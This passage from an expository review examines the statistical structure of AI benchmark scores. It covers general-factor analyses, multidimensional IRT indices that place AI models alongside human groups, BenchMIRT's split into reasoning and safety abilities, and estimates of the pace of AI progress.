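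Epoch AI warns that these correlations depend on the time span of the data. Its data for METR's Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank AI models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only AI models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks. A correlation of 0.68 may therefore reflect six years of progress more than differences between the AI models a buyer would compare today.

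### "Claudiness"

Greg Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which Epoch AI published after the release of Gemini 3 in late 2025, looks for what remains in benchmark scores after accounting for the general factor. Burnham started with the data behind the ECI, keeping benchmarks from 2023 or later and AI models with at least eight scores. He converted the scores to logits and filled in each missing one by averaging those of the five most similar AI models, giving the closest ones more weight. He then ran a principal component analysis.

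The first component explained about half the variance. Its listed weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for FrontierMath's hardest tier to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so it looks like general capability. The second component was borderline in a comparison with components from random data, and the rest were no larger than noise.

The second component gives positive weight to benchmarks in which an AI model acts as an agent, for example by operating a computer, and negative weight to vision tests and very hard mathematics. A colleague of Burnham's looked at the list and said, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

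A borderline result is weak evidence, and the method used to fill in missing scores makes it harder to judge. Borrowing scores from similar AI models creates some agreement between benchmarks, which random tables lack unless their gaps are filled the same way. But the rank-two fit to the BenchPress table also has several Claude models at one end of its second factor and competition mathematics at the other. The two tables share many AI models and benchmarks, so this isn't independent confirmation, though the pattern does at least appear with both methods.

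### Does the general factor weaken over time?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute asked whether the general factor has changed as AI models have developed. The paper's table covers 39 AI models and 14 benchmarks, with 246 of its 546 cells filled. Krakauer didn't fill the gaps, so each analysis uses only AI models with a score on every benchmark involved. That leaves 19 models for a set of five benchmarks and 22 for a set of four.

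The first component explains 90% of the variance on the five benchmarks, partly because newer AI models tend to score higher on all of them. To remove this trend, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analyzed the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The first component's share fell to 77%, but all the correlations were still positive, and parallel analysis still supported only one component.

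He then split the AI models into four periods and used the set of four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and the coding test HumanEval.

| Period | AI models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers all followed the same recipe in 2023, making AI models larger, and then began to specialize in reasoning, code or tool use. There are too few AI models in the data to support this explanation. In his own check, the first component of a shuffled table with seven AI models reaches 64% one time in twenty, and it would do so more often with four. The last row is therefore compatible with a strong general factor, a weak one or none. Krakauer says that the data for this period are too limited for a test.

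The fall from 92% to 80% is based on more AI models, but it could have a cause other than specialization. As scores on MMLU and GSM8K approach the maximum, the real differences between models shrink while the noise in each score does not, which would weaken the correlations.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks became negative, with an average of -0.24. Most of this results from the subtraction itself, though Krakauer reads it as a sign of trade-offs between abilities. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so after the subtraction each AI model's five remainders add up to roughly zero. Five numbers that have to cancel out correlate negatively, at about -1/4 on average. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlate at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests a division between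 hard reasoning and routine execution, but 19 AI models are too few to confirm it.

### Construct validity and model size

Researchers can find a strong general factor without knowing what it measures. Construct validity is psychologists' term for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, and part of the evidence for it comes from correlations. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and more strongly than they do with scores on a history quiz (discriminant validity). If all benchmarks correlate equally with one another, the scores don't show that the mathematics benchmarks measure mathematics. Federiakin adds that test developers have to rule out other causes of a difference in scores, including other abilities and chance.

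In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) is concerned that a factor that seems to be general ability could just reflect model size. Larger AI models have more parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, and do better on nearly everything. Ilić and Gignac's general factor correlates with the parameter count at 0.54. *AI Cartography* (2026) links about 40% of the variation in its scores to size.

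Kearns compared the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. He then predicted each task's scores from model size alone, subtracted the predictions and correlated what was left. The average fell to 0.48, so model size accounts for part of the agreement between tasks but not most of it.

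His "structured capabilities" model puts size inside the factor analysis. It has two steps:

transformed scores = L × f + error

f = w × log(n) + remainder

Here f is a list of five capabilities for one AI model, L holds the loadings of the 19 tasks on them, n is the number of parameters, and w lists one coefficient per capability. If a capability's coefficient is 0.5, doubling the parameters raises its expected level by 0.5 × log(2), or 0.35. The remainder allows AI models of the same size to have different capability levels. An ordinary factor analysis has only the first step.

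The transformation is an inverted IRT curve with an allowance for guessing:

transformed score = β + (1/α) × log((b - c) / (1 - b))

where b is the raw score, c is the score from guessing, β is the task's difficulty and α is its slope. On a four-option test, a score of 70% makes the fraction 0.45/0.30, or 1.5, and its logarithm is 0.41.

An ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores produced one factor that explained 72% of the shared variance. In the structured version, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns describes the first as simple counting and parsing, the second as common sense and reasoning, and the third, found mostly in the largest AI models, as keeping track of many steps. He concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by model size.

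His other results don't support that conclusion. He also ran an ordinary factor analysis on the transformed scores, without any information about size, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the variation. The transformation broke up the dominant factor, and adding size changed almost nothing. The split also doesn't rule out a general ability, because this kind of analysis lets the factors correlate, and a general ability could be what they have in common. Size explained only 47% of the variation in the original dominant factor.

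Kearns then tested how well capabilities estimated from 18 tasks predict scores on another task. He hid one task at a time, used the lowest 80% of its scores to learn how they depend on the estimated capabilities, and predicted the top 20%. The table gives the mean squared error on the transformed scale.

| Method | Average error over 19 tasks |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
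| Size alone | 3.561 |

The structured version beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). A single task, working out when a person was free to do something, accounts for about 70% of the gap between the two averages. Kearns also computed the principal components from raw scores, following the earlier method of Ruan and colleagues, so some of the advantage may again come from the transformation rather than the structure. The table does clearly show that a model's results on other tasks predict its score far better than its size does, so the capabilities reflect a good deal besides size.

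### A 2026 test with release dates

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) adjusts for release date instead of parameter count, because developers of the best AI models rarely publish parameter counts. The data are from July 2026 and come from one organization, Artificial Analysis, which runs every test itself, so differences in testing set-up can't explain the results. Of 421 entries, 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Some of the 96 are the same AI model at different reasoning settings, so they provide less information than 96 different models would.

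Zhu found an average rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks, and parallel analysis supported keeping one factor. Zhu also extracted three factors to measure how dominant the first was, and it accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance. Release date explained about half of the variation in that first factor. Removing the trend with date lowered the factor's share by 14.9 percentage points, just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance for a large effect.

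Four of the benchmarks test work with economic value, such as professional assignments and customer service at a bank. They did not form a separate factor. Zhu then hid each of the four in turn and predicted it from the other 11 benchmarks, once with a single factor and once with three. Using three factors reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better. These results are for linear regression methods, which predicted best. With methods based on decision trees, the single factor predicted better.

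Parallel analysis of this table supports a single factor, but the linear version of the prediction test suggests that one factor isn't enough. These results can both be right, because parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it stands out from noise, whereas a prediction can benefit from many small differences that don't stand out individually. The improvement of about 4% of the variance is real information, but a single-number index loses little by ignoring it. The case for indices with several abilities, which the next section covers, has to depend on how the extra numbers are useful.

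### Three readings of a dominant factor

One possible explanation for the correlations is that AI models have a real general ability, and improving it improves performance on every task. Burnham calls this the "deep" world. In his "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want AI models that can do many things, and the richest developers pay to improve all of them. A third possibility is that the benchmarks resemble each other. Most consist of short written problems with one right answer, and they may require many of the same small skills.

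Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests can correlate without a general ability. Suppose there are hundreds of unrelated skills, all equally important, and each of two tests uses 60 of them. If 45 are the same, the scores will correlate at 45/60, or 0.75. A factor analysis of such tests would find a strong general factor that correctly summarizes the scores, even though no single ability produces them.

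Adjusting for size or date can't show which of the first two readings is correct. If larger AI models score higher because size gives them more general ability, then removing the effect of size removes that ability too. The correlation that remains might reflect general ability, or better training data and more careful tuning, which neither size nor date fully captures.

An experiment would give much stronger evidence than these correlations. Researchers could train copies of one AI model on different narrow subjects, then test every copy on every benchmark. If training on chemistry also improved legal reasoning and chess, that would be evidence of a general ability. If only chemistry improved, scores must rise together because developers train for everything at once. If the gains were largest on the tests most like the training, shared skills would be the better explanation. None of the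 studies above did this, because they all used existing scores.

Burnham suggests an easier check, which is to find a benchmark of something unusual that no developer has trained for and see whether scores on it follow the general factor. Outsiders can't easily tell what counts as unusual, because they don't know what the AI models were trained on. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract attention, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

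For now, the evidence is against the simplest version of each reading. Epoch AI's correlations across categories are not much lower than those within them, which suggests that covering the same subjects is not the only reason benchmarks agree. Adjusting for size or date did not remove most of the correlation, so neither seems to be the whole explanation. Claude models are consistently better at agentic work than at mathematics, which would be odd if developers could only raise one general ability.

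One number summarizes existing AI models' scores well under either reading, so which reading is right matters little for ranking them. It matters a lot for an AI model built in a new way. In the deep world, good results on a few benchmarks are a reason to expect good results on the rest, while in the contingent world this is true only if the developer has also worked on the rest.

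## Several abilities at once: the four-axis index and BenchMIRT

A single number summarizes AI models' scores fairly well, but it works much less well when human scores on the same tests are included. On ARC-AGI's visual puzzles, a group of science and engineering graduates scored 98% and ordinary online workers scored 77%. On GPQA Diamond, highly skilled experts in other fields scored 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Many AI models do better on GPQA Diamond than on ARC-AGI.

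A one-axis scale like the ECI can't represent both results. All its slopes are positive, so if a person has a higher expected score than an AI model on ARC-AGI, the person must have the higher ability, and therefore a higher expected score on GPQA Diamond too.

### People on a single scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, posted in March 2026, kept the single ability and added groups of people to Ho and colleagues' data as if each group were an AI model. The lab took the human scores from published studies. It left out eight of the 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, because they are easy for people and were hard for AI. The remaining tests are mostly technical and scientific.

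| Group | Ability | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average Human | 0.55 | |
| Skilled Generalist (educated, but in another field) | 1.54 | just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Domain Expert | 2.54 | equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 2.97 | above GPT-5 (2.81) |
| Top Performer | 4.53 | far above GPT-5 |

The order is plausible, but most groups have only two to four scores. The Top Performer's estimated ability is based on a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, who scored 90% on the hardest MATH problems, and the best player on GeoBench, who scored 90% at identifying where photographs were taken. The groups are also debatable. In its later four-axis index, the lab counted the medallist as a Domain Expert and moved an MMLU score of 89.8% from Domain Expert to a new group for the best high-school students.

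When the lab put the eight benchmarks back, the Average Human came out above both the Skilled Generalist and the Domain Expert. Most of the Average Human's scores come from common-sense tests. Those tests rank as difficult on the scale because AI models struggled with them, so a high score on them implies high ability. Experts had mostly taken hard science tests and got no credit for common sense.

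Missing data explain part of this reversal. When the lab assumed that generalists and experts would score 100% on every test where average people scored above 90%, most expert groups moved back above the Average Human. The Average Human's estimated ability was still too high because the lab had no scores for average people on the hardest tests, and those scores would have lowered it.

### Four abilities for each test-taker

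Multidimensional item response theory (MIRT) replaces the single ability with several. *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt* gives the example of a reading test that may depend on vocabulary, sentence processing and comprehension of whole passages. Fitting one ability to such a test can distort people's scores and especially conclusions about how much they have improved.

In September 2026 the lab published a version of its index with four abilities. For test-taker m and benchmark b, the expected score is

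g_b + (1 - g_b) × sigmoid(a_b1 × θ_m1 + a_b2 × θ_m2 + a_b3 × θ_m3 + a_b4 × θ_m4 - d_b)

The four θ values are the test-taker's abilities, and the four a values are the benchmark's loadings, which must be positive. The model subtracts the difficulty, d_b, from the weighted sum of abilities. The guessing floor, g_b, is 0.25 for a four-option test. Actual scores follow a beta distribution around the expected score, as in the Bayesian ECI, and each benchmark has its own noise level.

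The formula is compensatory, meaning that a strong ability can make up for a weak one. For example, a four-option physics test with questions embedded in long passages might depend on reading and physics, each with a loading of 1, and have a difficulty of 2.

| | Reading | Physics | Expected score | Score if both abilities are essential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 0 | 80% | 43% |
| Model B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 80% | 54% |

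For both AI models, the abilities add up to 3. Subtracting the difficulty leaves 1, and 0.25 + 0.75 × sigmoid(1) is 0.80. However, A is excellent at reading but poor at physics, so it seems unlikely to do as well as B. The last column uses a non-compensatory formula, which gives each ability its own S-shaped curve (here with a difficulty of 1), multiplies the curves together, and then allows for guessing.

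The lab also tried a non-compensatory version, but the fit did not converge. A compromise between the two formulas converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions. The lab's choice of formula therefore reflects what could be fitted to so little data, and is only weak evidence that abilities really add up in this way.

### When repeated fits disagree

Only 6% of the table is filled in, and a typical test-taker has about six scores for estimating four abilities. Each benchmark adds six more unknowns: four loadings, a difficulty and a noise level. Many combinations of abilities and loadings fit such data equally well, and repeated runs of the fitting software produced two different sets of axes.

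The lab added two assumptions. The first is a strict order among groups of people. For example, a Domain Expert must be at least as good as a Skilled Generalist on every axis, and a committee must be at least as good as one of its members. The second is that each release in a model family, such as Claude Opus, is expected to improve on the one before, by more if more time has passed, though the data can outweigh this expectation.

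The lab compared versions by estimating how well each predicts scores left out of the fit. For each version, it added up the log probability densities that the version assigned to the actual scores, so a higher total is better. The table shows each total relative to the final version's, with its standard error.

| Version | Runs | Sets of axes found | Relative total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One axis | 10 | 1 | -1,000 ± 33 |
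| Four axes, no added assumptions | 12 | 2 | -107 ± 18 |
| Four axes, human order only | 12 | 2 | -109 ± 17 |
| Four axes, both assumptions | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Three axes, both assumptions | 12 | 2 | -191 ± 14 |

Four axes predict far better than one even without either assumption, so most of the gain over one axis comes from the extra axes. Ordering the human groups does not measurably improve prediction. The improvement of about 107 appears only when the family assumption is added as well.

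Two features of the comparison favor the four-axis version. The one-axis fit here includes the benchmarks that are easy for people, on which a single axis was bound to do badly. The table also treats each reasoning setting of an AI model as a separate entry, so a hidden score may be easy to predict from the same AI model's scores at another setting. Zeng and Papailiopoulos avoided this problem in BenchPress by removing near-duplicates. The comparison doesn't show how well four axes would predict the scores of an entirely new AI model.

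### What the four axes contain

The lab named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most exclusively.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT (visual puzzles) |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | WMDP chemistry and biology, GPQA science questions, FrontierMath |
| Agentic Capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro (long tasks) |
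| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and similar older question-answering tests |

The best AI models rank above every human group on the scientific axis. On GPQA Diamond, the best AI model scores 95% and experts in the subject score 81%. On WMDP's chemistry questions, the figures are 81% and 43%. But every AI model since 2023 ranks above people on this axis, which the lab takes as a sign that the tests measure broad recall more than the ability to do science. On Fluid Intelligence, the best AI models rank above the average person but below experts in most of the lab's runs.

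On Legacy QA, people rank above the best AI models, but no frontier model has been tested on the eight benchmarks that define the axis most purely. The AI models that were tested on them date from mid-2024 or earlier, and most already scored around 90%. The lab's assumptions therefore largely determine where current frontier models fall on this axis, and the lab left the axis out of its forecasts.

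### How far the assumptions decide the answer

The gain in prediction and the contrast between ARC-AGI and GPQA both support using more than one axis, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the added assumptions. The choice of these particular four axes is less certain, because rotating all the abilities and loadings together leaves every prediction unchanged, as with EmbedLLM's vectors. Requiring positive loadings rules out only some of these rotations.

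Requiring experts to be at least as good as generalists on every axis rules out other rotations of the axes. Suppose an expert has abilities of (3, 1) and a generalist has (1, 1). Rotating the axes by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (y, -x), gives (1, -3) and (1, -1). Every predicted score stays the same, but the expert is now worse on the second axis. The family assumption also affects the choice of axes, because it favors those along which successive releases improve.

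Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. In those four runs, the nine groups averaged 2.71 units lower on Agentic Capabilities and 1.58 units higher on Legacy QA. These shifts are large, given that the lab's forecasts generally exclude an AI model whose ability has a standard deviation above 0.33. On agentic tasks, the best AI models are roughly level with the Skilled Generalist in the six runs but close to passing every human group in the four. On Fluid Intelligence, they are above the Average Human in the six runs but still below in the four.

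Both solutions fit the scores equally well. The lab bases its main results on the solution that six of the ten runs reached, but the split may only reflect where the runs started, so it doesn't mean that solution has a 60% probability of being right. The two solutions disagree most about agentic ability, where human data are scarcest. The lab's only clearly agentic human baseline is a score of 72% on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, from people unfamiliar with the software. The estimates of agentic ability for experts and committees come mainly from the imposed order and from their results on other kinds of tests.

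ADeLe avoids choosing axes after the fact by defining them beforehand with 18 rubrics. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* places human reference groups on ADeLe's scales and finds that language models overtook good students aged 13 to 14 in 2023 and 2024 wherever a comparison was feasible. Each scale keeps the same meaning when new test-takers are added, but people have to decide in advance which abilities matter.

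### BenchMIRT: several abilities behind each item

The four-axis index gives a benchmark a single set of loadings, even if its questions test different things. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, estimates loadings for each question instead. It extends the single-ability IRT that Hofmann and colleagues used at the same institute. The general formula for item-level MIRT is

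P(m answers j correctly) = sigmoid(a_j · θ_m + d_j)

where a_j holds item j's loadings and a higher d_j means an easier item. IrtNet uses nearly the same formula but computes an item's loadings from its text. MIRT estimates them only from which AI models got the item right, so items with similar wording can have quite different loadings.

Ai2 fitted BenchMIRT to the results of 100 AI models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks measure general reasoning and ten measure safety, but Ai2 gave BenchMIRT no information about which were which. The fit produced two dominant abilities, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety, and the same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

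The table shows how AI models' scores on seven of the benchmarks correlate with their two estimated abilities. In Ai2's figures, AI models with higher values for the safety ability do worse on safety tests. The direction of an axis is arbitrary, and the table reverses this one so that higher values mean safer models.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
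| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| MATH | mathematics | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| HarmBench | refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | mostly refusing disguised harmful requests | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | not relying on stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | lacking or withholding dangerous knowledge | -0.89 | -0.21 |

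Some of this agreement is built in, because BenchMIRT estimated the abilities from answers to these same benchmarks. The mismatches are more informative. BBQ is usually grouped with safety tests, but its scores follow general reasoning almost exclusively. One of its questions is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. An AI model has to keep track of who is who and use the evidence in the text, so a wrong answer may come from poor reading rather than prejudice about age.

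WMDP contains questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity whose answers could help someone cause harm. The safety version gives credit for refusing or failing to answer, so models that reason better score lower. The four-axis index also includes WMDP's chemistry and biology questions, but it counts correct answers as successes and uses the questions to help define its scientific axis. In both systems, WMDP scores depend mainly on knowledge and reasoning.

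### Different signals inside one benchmark

BenchMIRT also found groups of questions that behave differently from the rest of their benchmark. WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, which test whether an AI model refuses too readily. Success on the harmless prompts is more closely associated with general reasoning than with safety. This doesn't show in the benchmark's overall correlation of 0.90 with safety because the harmless prompts are only a ninth of the total.

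In HarmBench, the exceptions are the copyright questions, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". Success on these is much less closely linked to safety than success on requests for phishing emails. An AI model could therefore raise its HarmBench score by refusing to recite song lyrics, without becoming any less likely to help with fraud.

Benchmark averages can't reveal such differences. If one AI model scores 90% on harmful prompts and 50% on harmless ones, and another scores 50% and 90%, both average 70% on a test with equal numbers of each.

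Averages of whole benchmarks can go wrong in the same way. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) combined two tests that reward refusing harmful requests with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. AI models that refuse a lot do well on the first two and badly on the third. The average correlation between the three tests was -0.18. Ranking the models using 25 adaptively chosen items gave a rank correlation of 0.79 with their ranking on the combined score.

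Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raised the average correlation to 0.78 and the recovery to 0.96. The combined score then coherently measures how strict an AI model is, but it also gives credit for refusing harmless requests. A user who wants a model that is both safe and helpful would do better to look at the scores separately.

### How many abilities the answers support

BenchMIRT correctly predicted whether an AI model would get a held-out question right 79% of the time. A simpler method, which assumes that an AI model does about as well on each question as on the benchmark overall, was correct 70% of the time. This is a weak baseline because it ignores differences in difficulty between questions. If an AI model gets 60% of a benchmark right, the baseline predicts that it will get every question right. IRT with a single ability could already improve on that by predicting failures on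 questions that other AI models often got wrong. The nine-point gain therefore doesn't measure how much the second ability contributes.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues more directly compared statistical models with one to four abilities. They fitted each one to the answers of 134 AI models to 5,055 items from eight safety benchmarks, then calculated the likelihood of all the answers from AI models left out of the fit. Dividing the logarithm of this likelihood by the number of answers gives the average log probability per answer.

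| Abilities | Log-likelihood | Typical probability per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | -281,521 | 66.0% |
| 2 | -266,803 | 67.4% |
| 3 | -260,009 | 68.1% |
| 4 | -257,724 | 68.4% |

Adding a second ability improves the model most, and each further ability improves it less. The gain per answer is small but adds up over thousands of items. BIC, which penalizes extra parameters, is best with two abilities. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that at least two abilities are robust and that a third adds modest further structure.

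These abilities differ from BenchMIRT's. Even with only one ability, the other study's fit places HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard at opposite ends of an axis for how strictly models refuse. BenchMIRT instead groups the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak with general reasoning, probably partly because its data include six reasoning benchmarks, while the other study has only safety tests. Ai2 also warns that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different abilities. Finding safety and reasoning abilities in a collection of safety and reasoning tests is reassuring, but it doesn't show that AI models have exactly two abilities.

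### What item-level data can and cannot add

Evaluators can use item-level data to shorten a test by keeping its most informative questions. Ai2 ranked questions by how well they separate strong and weak AI models, while keeping a mix of difficulties. A tenth of the questions generally gave nearly the same estimates of the models' underlying abilities as the full set, and half often came even closer. Ai2 acknowledges that someone could use the same information to remove the most revealing safety questions and produce a test that an unsafe model would pass.

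A plain average did slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking AI models by their expected results on randomly held-out questions. MIRT is more useful for learning what a benchmark measures or for predicting results on particular questions.

Adding more questions doesn't make up for having few AI models. With two abilities, BenchMIRT has to estimate three parameters for each question from at most 100 right or wrong answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' larger fits had up to about 25,000 parameters for 134 AI models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which statisticians developed the standard methods.

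MIRT also assumes that once an AI model's abilities are known, its answer to one question provides no information about its answer to another. Questions that share a passage can violate this assumption, because an AI model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. The fit would then count one misreading several times, and the effect of the shared passage could appear as a separate ability. *AI Cartography* found evidence of such dependence among questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard. An index fitted to benchmark averages is less affected, since each benchmark counts as one observation.

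The other obstacle is getting item-level results. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a rigorous science of AI evaluation needs them, but developers usually publish only totals. BenchMIRT's AI models had all come out by March 2025, whereas the four-axis index, which needs only totals, includes Claude Fable 5, a frontier model from 2026.

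## Reading the pace of AI progress from an ability scale

The main use of these scales is to measure how fast AI is improving. A single benchmark covers too short a period for this, since the best AI models soon reach its ceiling, but the ECI puts models from 2023 and 2026 on the same scale. Its fit doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't force the scores to rise steadily. To measure speed, though, the scale must both rank models correctly and have steps of equal size represent equal gains in ability at every level.

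### The trend at the frontier

Ho and colleagues estimated the pace of progress using only frontier models, those with the highest estimated ability of any model at their release. Their ability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or 13 points a year on the ECI scale. This is about the gap between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5, at 2.65. Repeating the fit on 100 random selections of benchmarks gave a median of 0.54 and a 95% range of 0.43 to 0.64, so the result doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. However, every selection came from the same collection, which Ho and colleagues think is skewed towards mathematics and reasoning.

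Dividing a gap in ability by the rate of progress gives the gap in time. In late 2025, the ten best AI models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is a little over four months of progress at this rate.

### From ability to hours of work

An ability of 2.65 means little on its own, so Ho and colleagues related their scale to the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR records how long people take to complete software tasks. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the AI models that had both figures. They checked the line on the rest and report an R² of 0.85. The formula is

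time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × ability - 4.58)

The table compares its results with METR's measurements, which Epoch AI has republished.

| AI model | Ability | Formula (minutes) | METR (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 8 | 19 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 91 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 137 |

The formula's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is off by more than a factor of two. An R² of 0.85 allows errors of this size because time horizons range from a few seconds to hours. The combined scale still predicts time horizons better than most single benchmarks. The R² for GPQA Diamond was 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath had an R² of 0.97, but this was based on only about ten AI models.

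The formula also converts the yearly trend into a doubling time. A year's gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, which is 2.9 doublings a year, or one every 4.1 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives about five months in its main text but about four in a footnote, which matches this calculation. A doubling time of five months corresponds to a trend of 0.45 units a year, the bottom of the confidence interval. The top of the interval, 0.67, gives 3.4 months.

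Ho and colleagues also extended the trend to October 2028, when ability would reach about 4.4, and converted this to a time horizon of 17 weeks (95% interval 2.6 to 30). Putting 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 calendar weeks (168 hours each) or 48 working weeks (40 hours each). Since 11 is closer to 17, the paper seems to use calendar weeks, and the forecast would be about four times as many working weeks. The forecast extrapolates from tasks of a few hours at most to tasks hundreds of times longer.

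### How much comes from better methods

AI models improve partly because developers train them with more computing power and partly because training methods get better. Ho and colleagues separated the two with a simple formula:

ability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in ability from more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

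The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's AI models, because models in one family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, reaching the same ability a year later would take about a sixth of the compute. With compute held constant, ability would rise by about 0.3 units a year, more than half of the total trend.

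The plausible range runs from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. It is wide because k is in the denominator of an exponent. If Δb is 0.3, a k of 0.2 gives a factor of 4.5, and a k of 0.1 gives a factor of 20. The LLaMA and LLaMA 2 families imply factors of 5 and 4, while LLaMA 3.1 implies 20, but each family has only four models. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

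They also looked for later AI models that matched an earlier one's ability with less compute. These comparisons implied that the compute needed falls by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. A single comparison can imply an absurd rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the factor would be 5^12, or more than 200 million. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, got a factor of 44 in one version of its analysis. The evidence shows that methods are improving quickly, but it leaves the rate very uncertain.

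### A test for acceleration

If AI systems begin to do much of the research that produces better AI systems, progress could speed up sharply. Ho and colleagues studied how soon they could detect such an acceleration using their scale. They simulated about 600 AI models and 30 benchmarks over ten years, doubling the pace of improvement in 2027, and gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They then estimated abilities from the scores and fitted two connected straight lines to the frontier. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the second line's slope to the first's was above a set value.

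With a realistic amount of noise, the test detected the acceleration within two to three months. Noise affected detection time more than any other factor. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average, whereas the size of the acceleration had little effect.

The test also raises many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the test caught every one, 100 periods would produce 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend the test only as a prompt for further investigation.

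On the real scores, the test placed a break in April 2024. The rate of progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95, just below the paper's threshold of 2. The paper also cites METR's time horizons, which suggest a similar change in 2024, when the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four.

### Epoch AI's later trends

Epoch AI has repeated the analysis with more data. The table gives the rates in ECI points per year, with Ho and colleagues' figures converted to that unit.

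| Analysis | Slower trend | Faster trend | Dividing line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, late 2025 | 8.4 | 16.4 | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | 8.3 | 15.5 | April 8, 2024 |
| Epoch AI, data to September 2026 | 6 | 14 | non-reasoning or reasoning model |

The second row comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which fitted two connected lines to 17 frontier models released since late 2021. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the break could have come anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on how heavily the comparison penalized the extra parameters. This is fairly good evidence that progress sped up, but it isn't good evidence of when or by how much.

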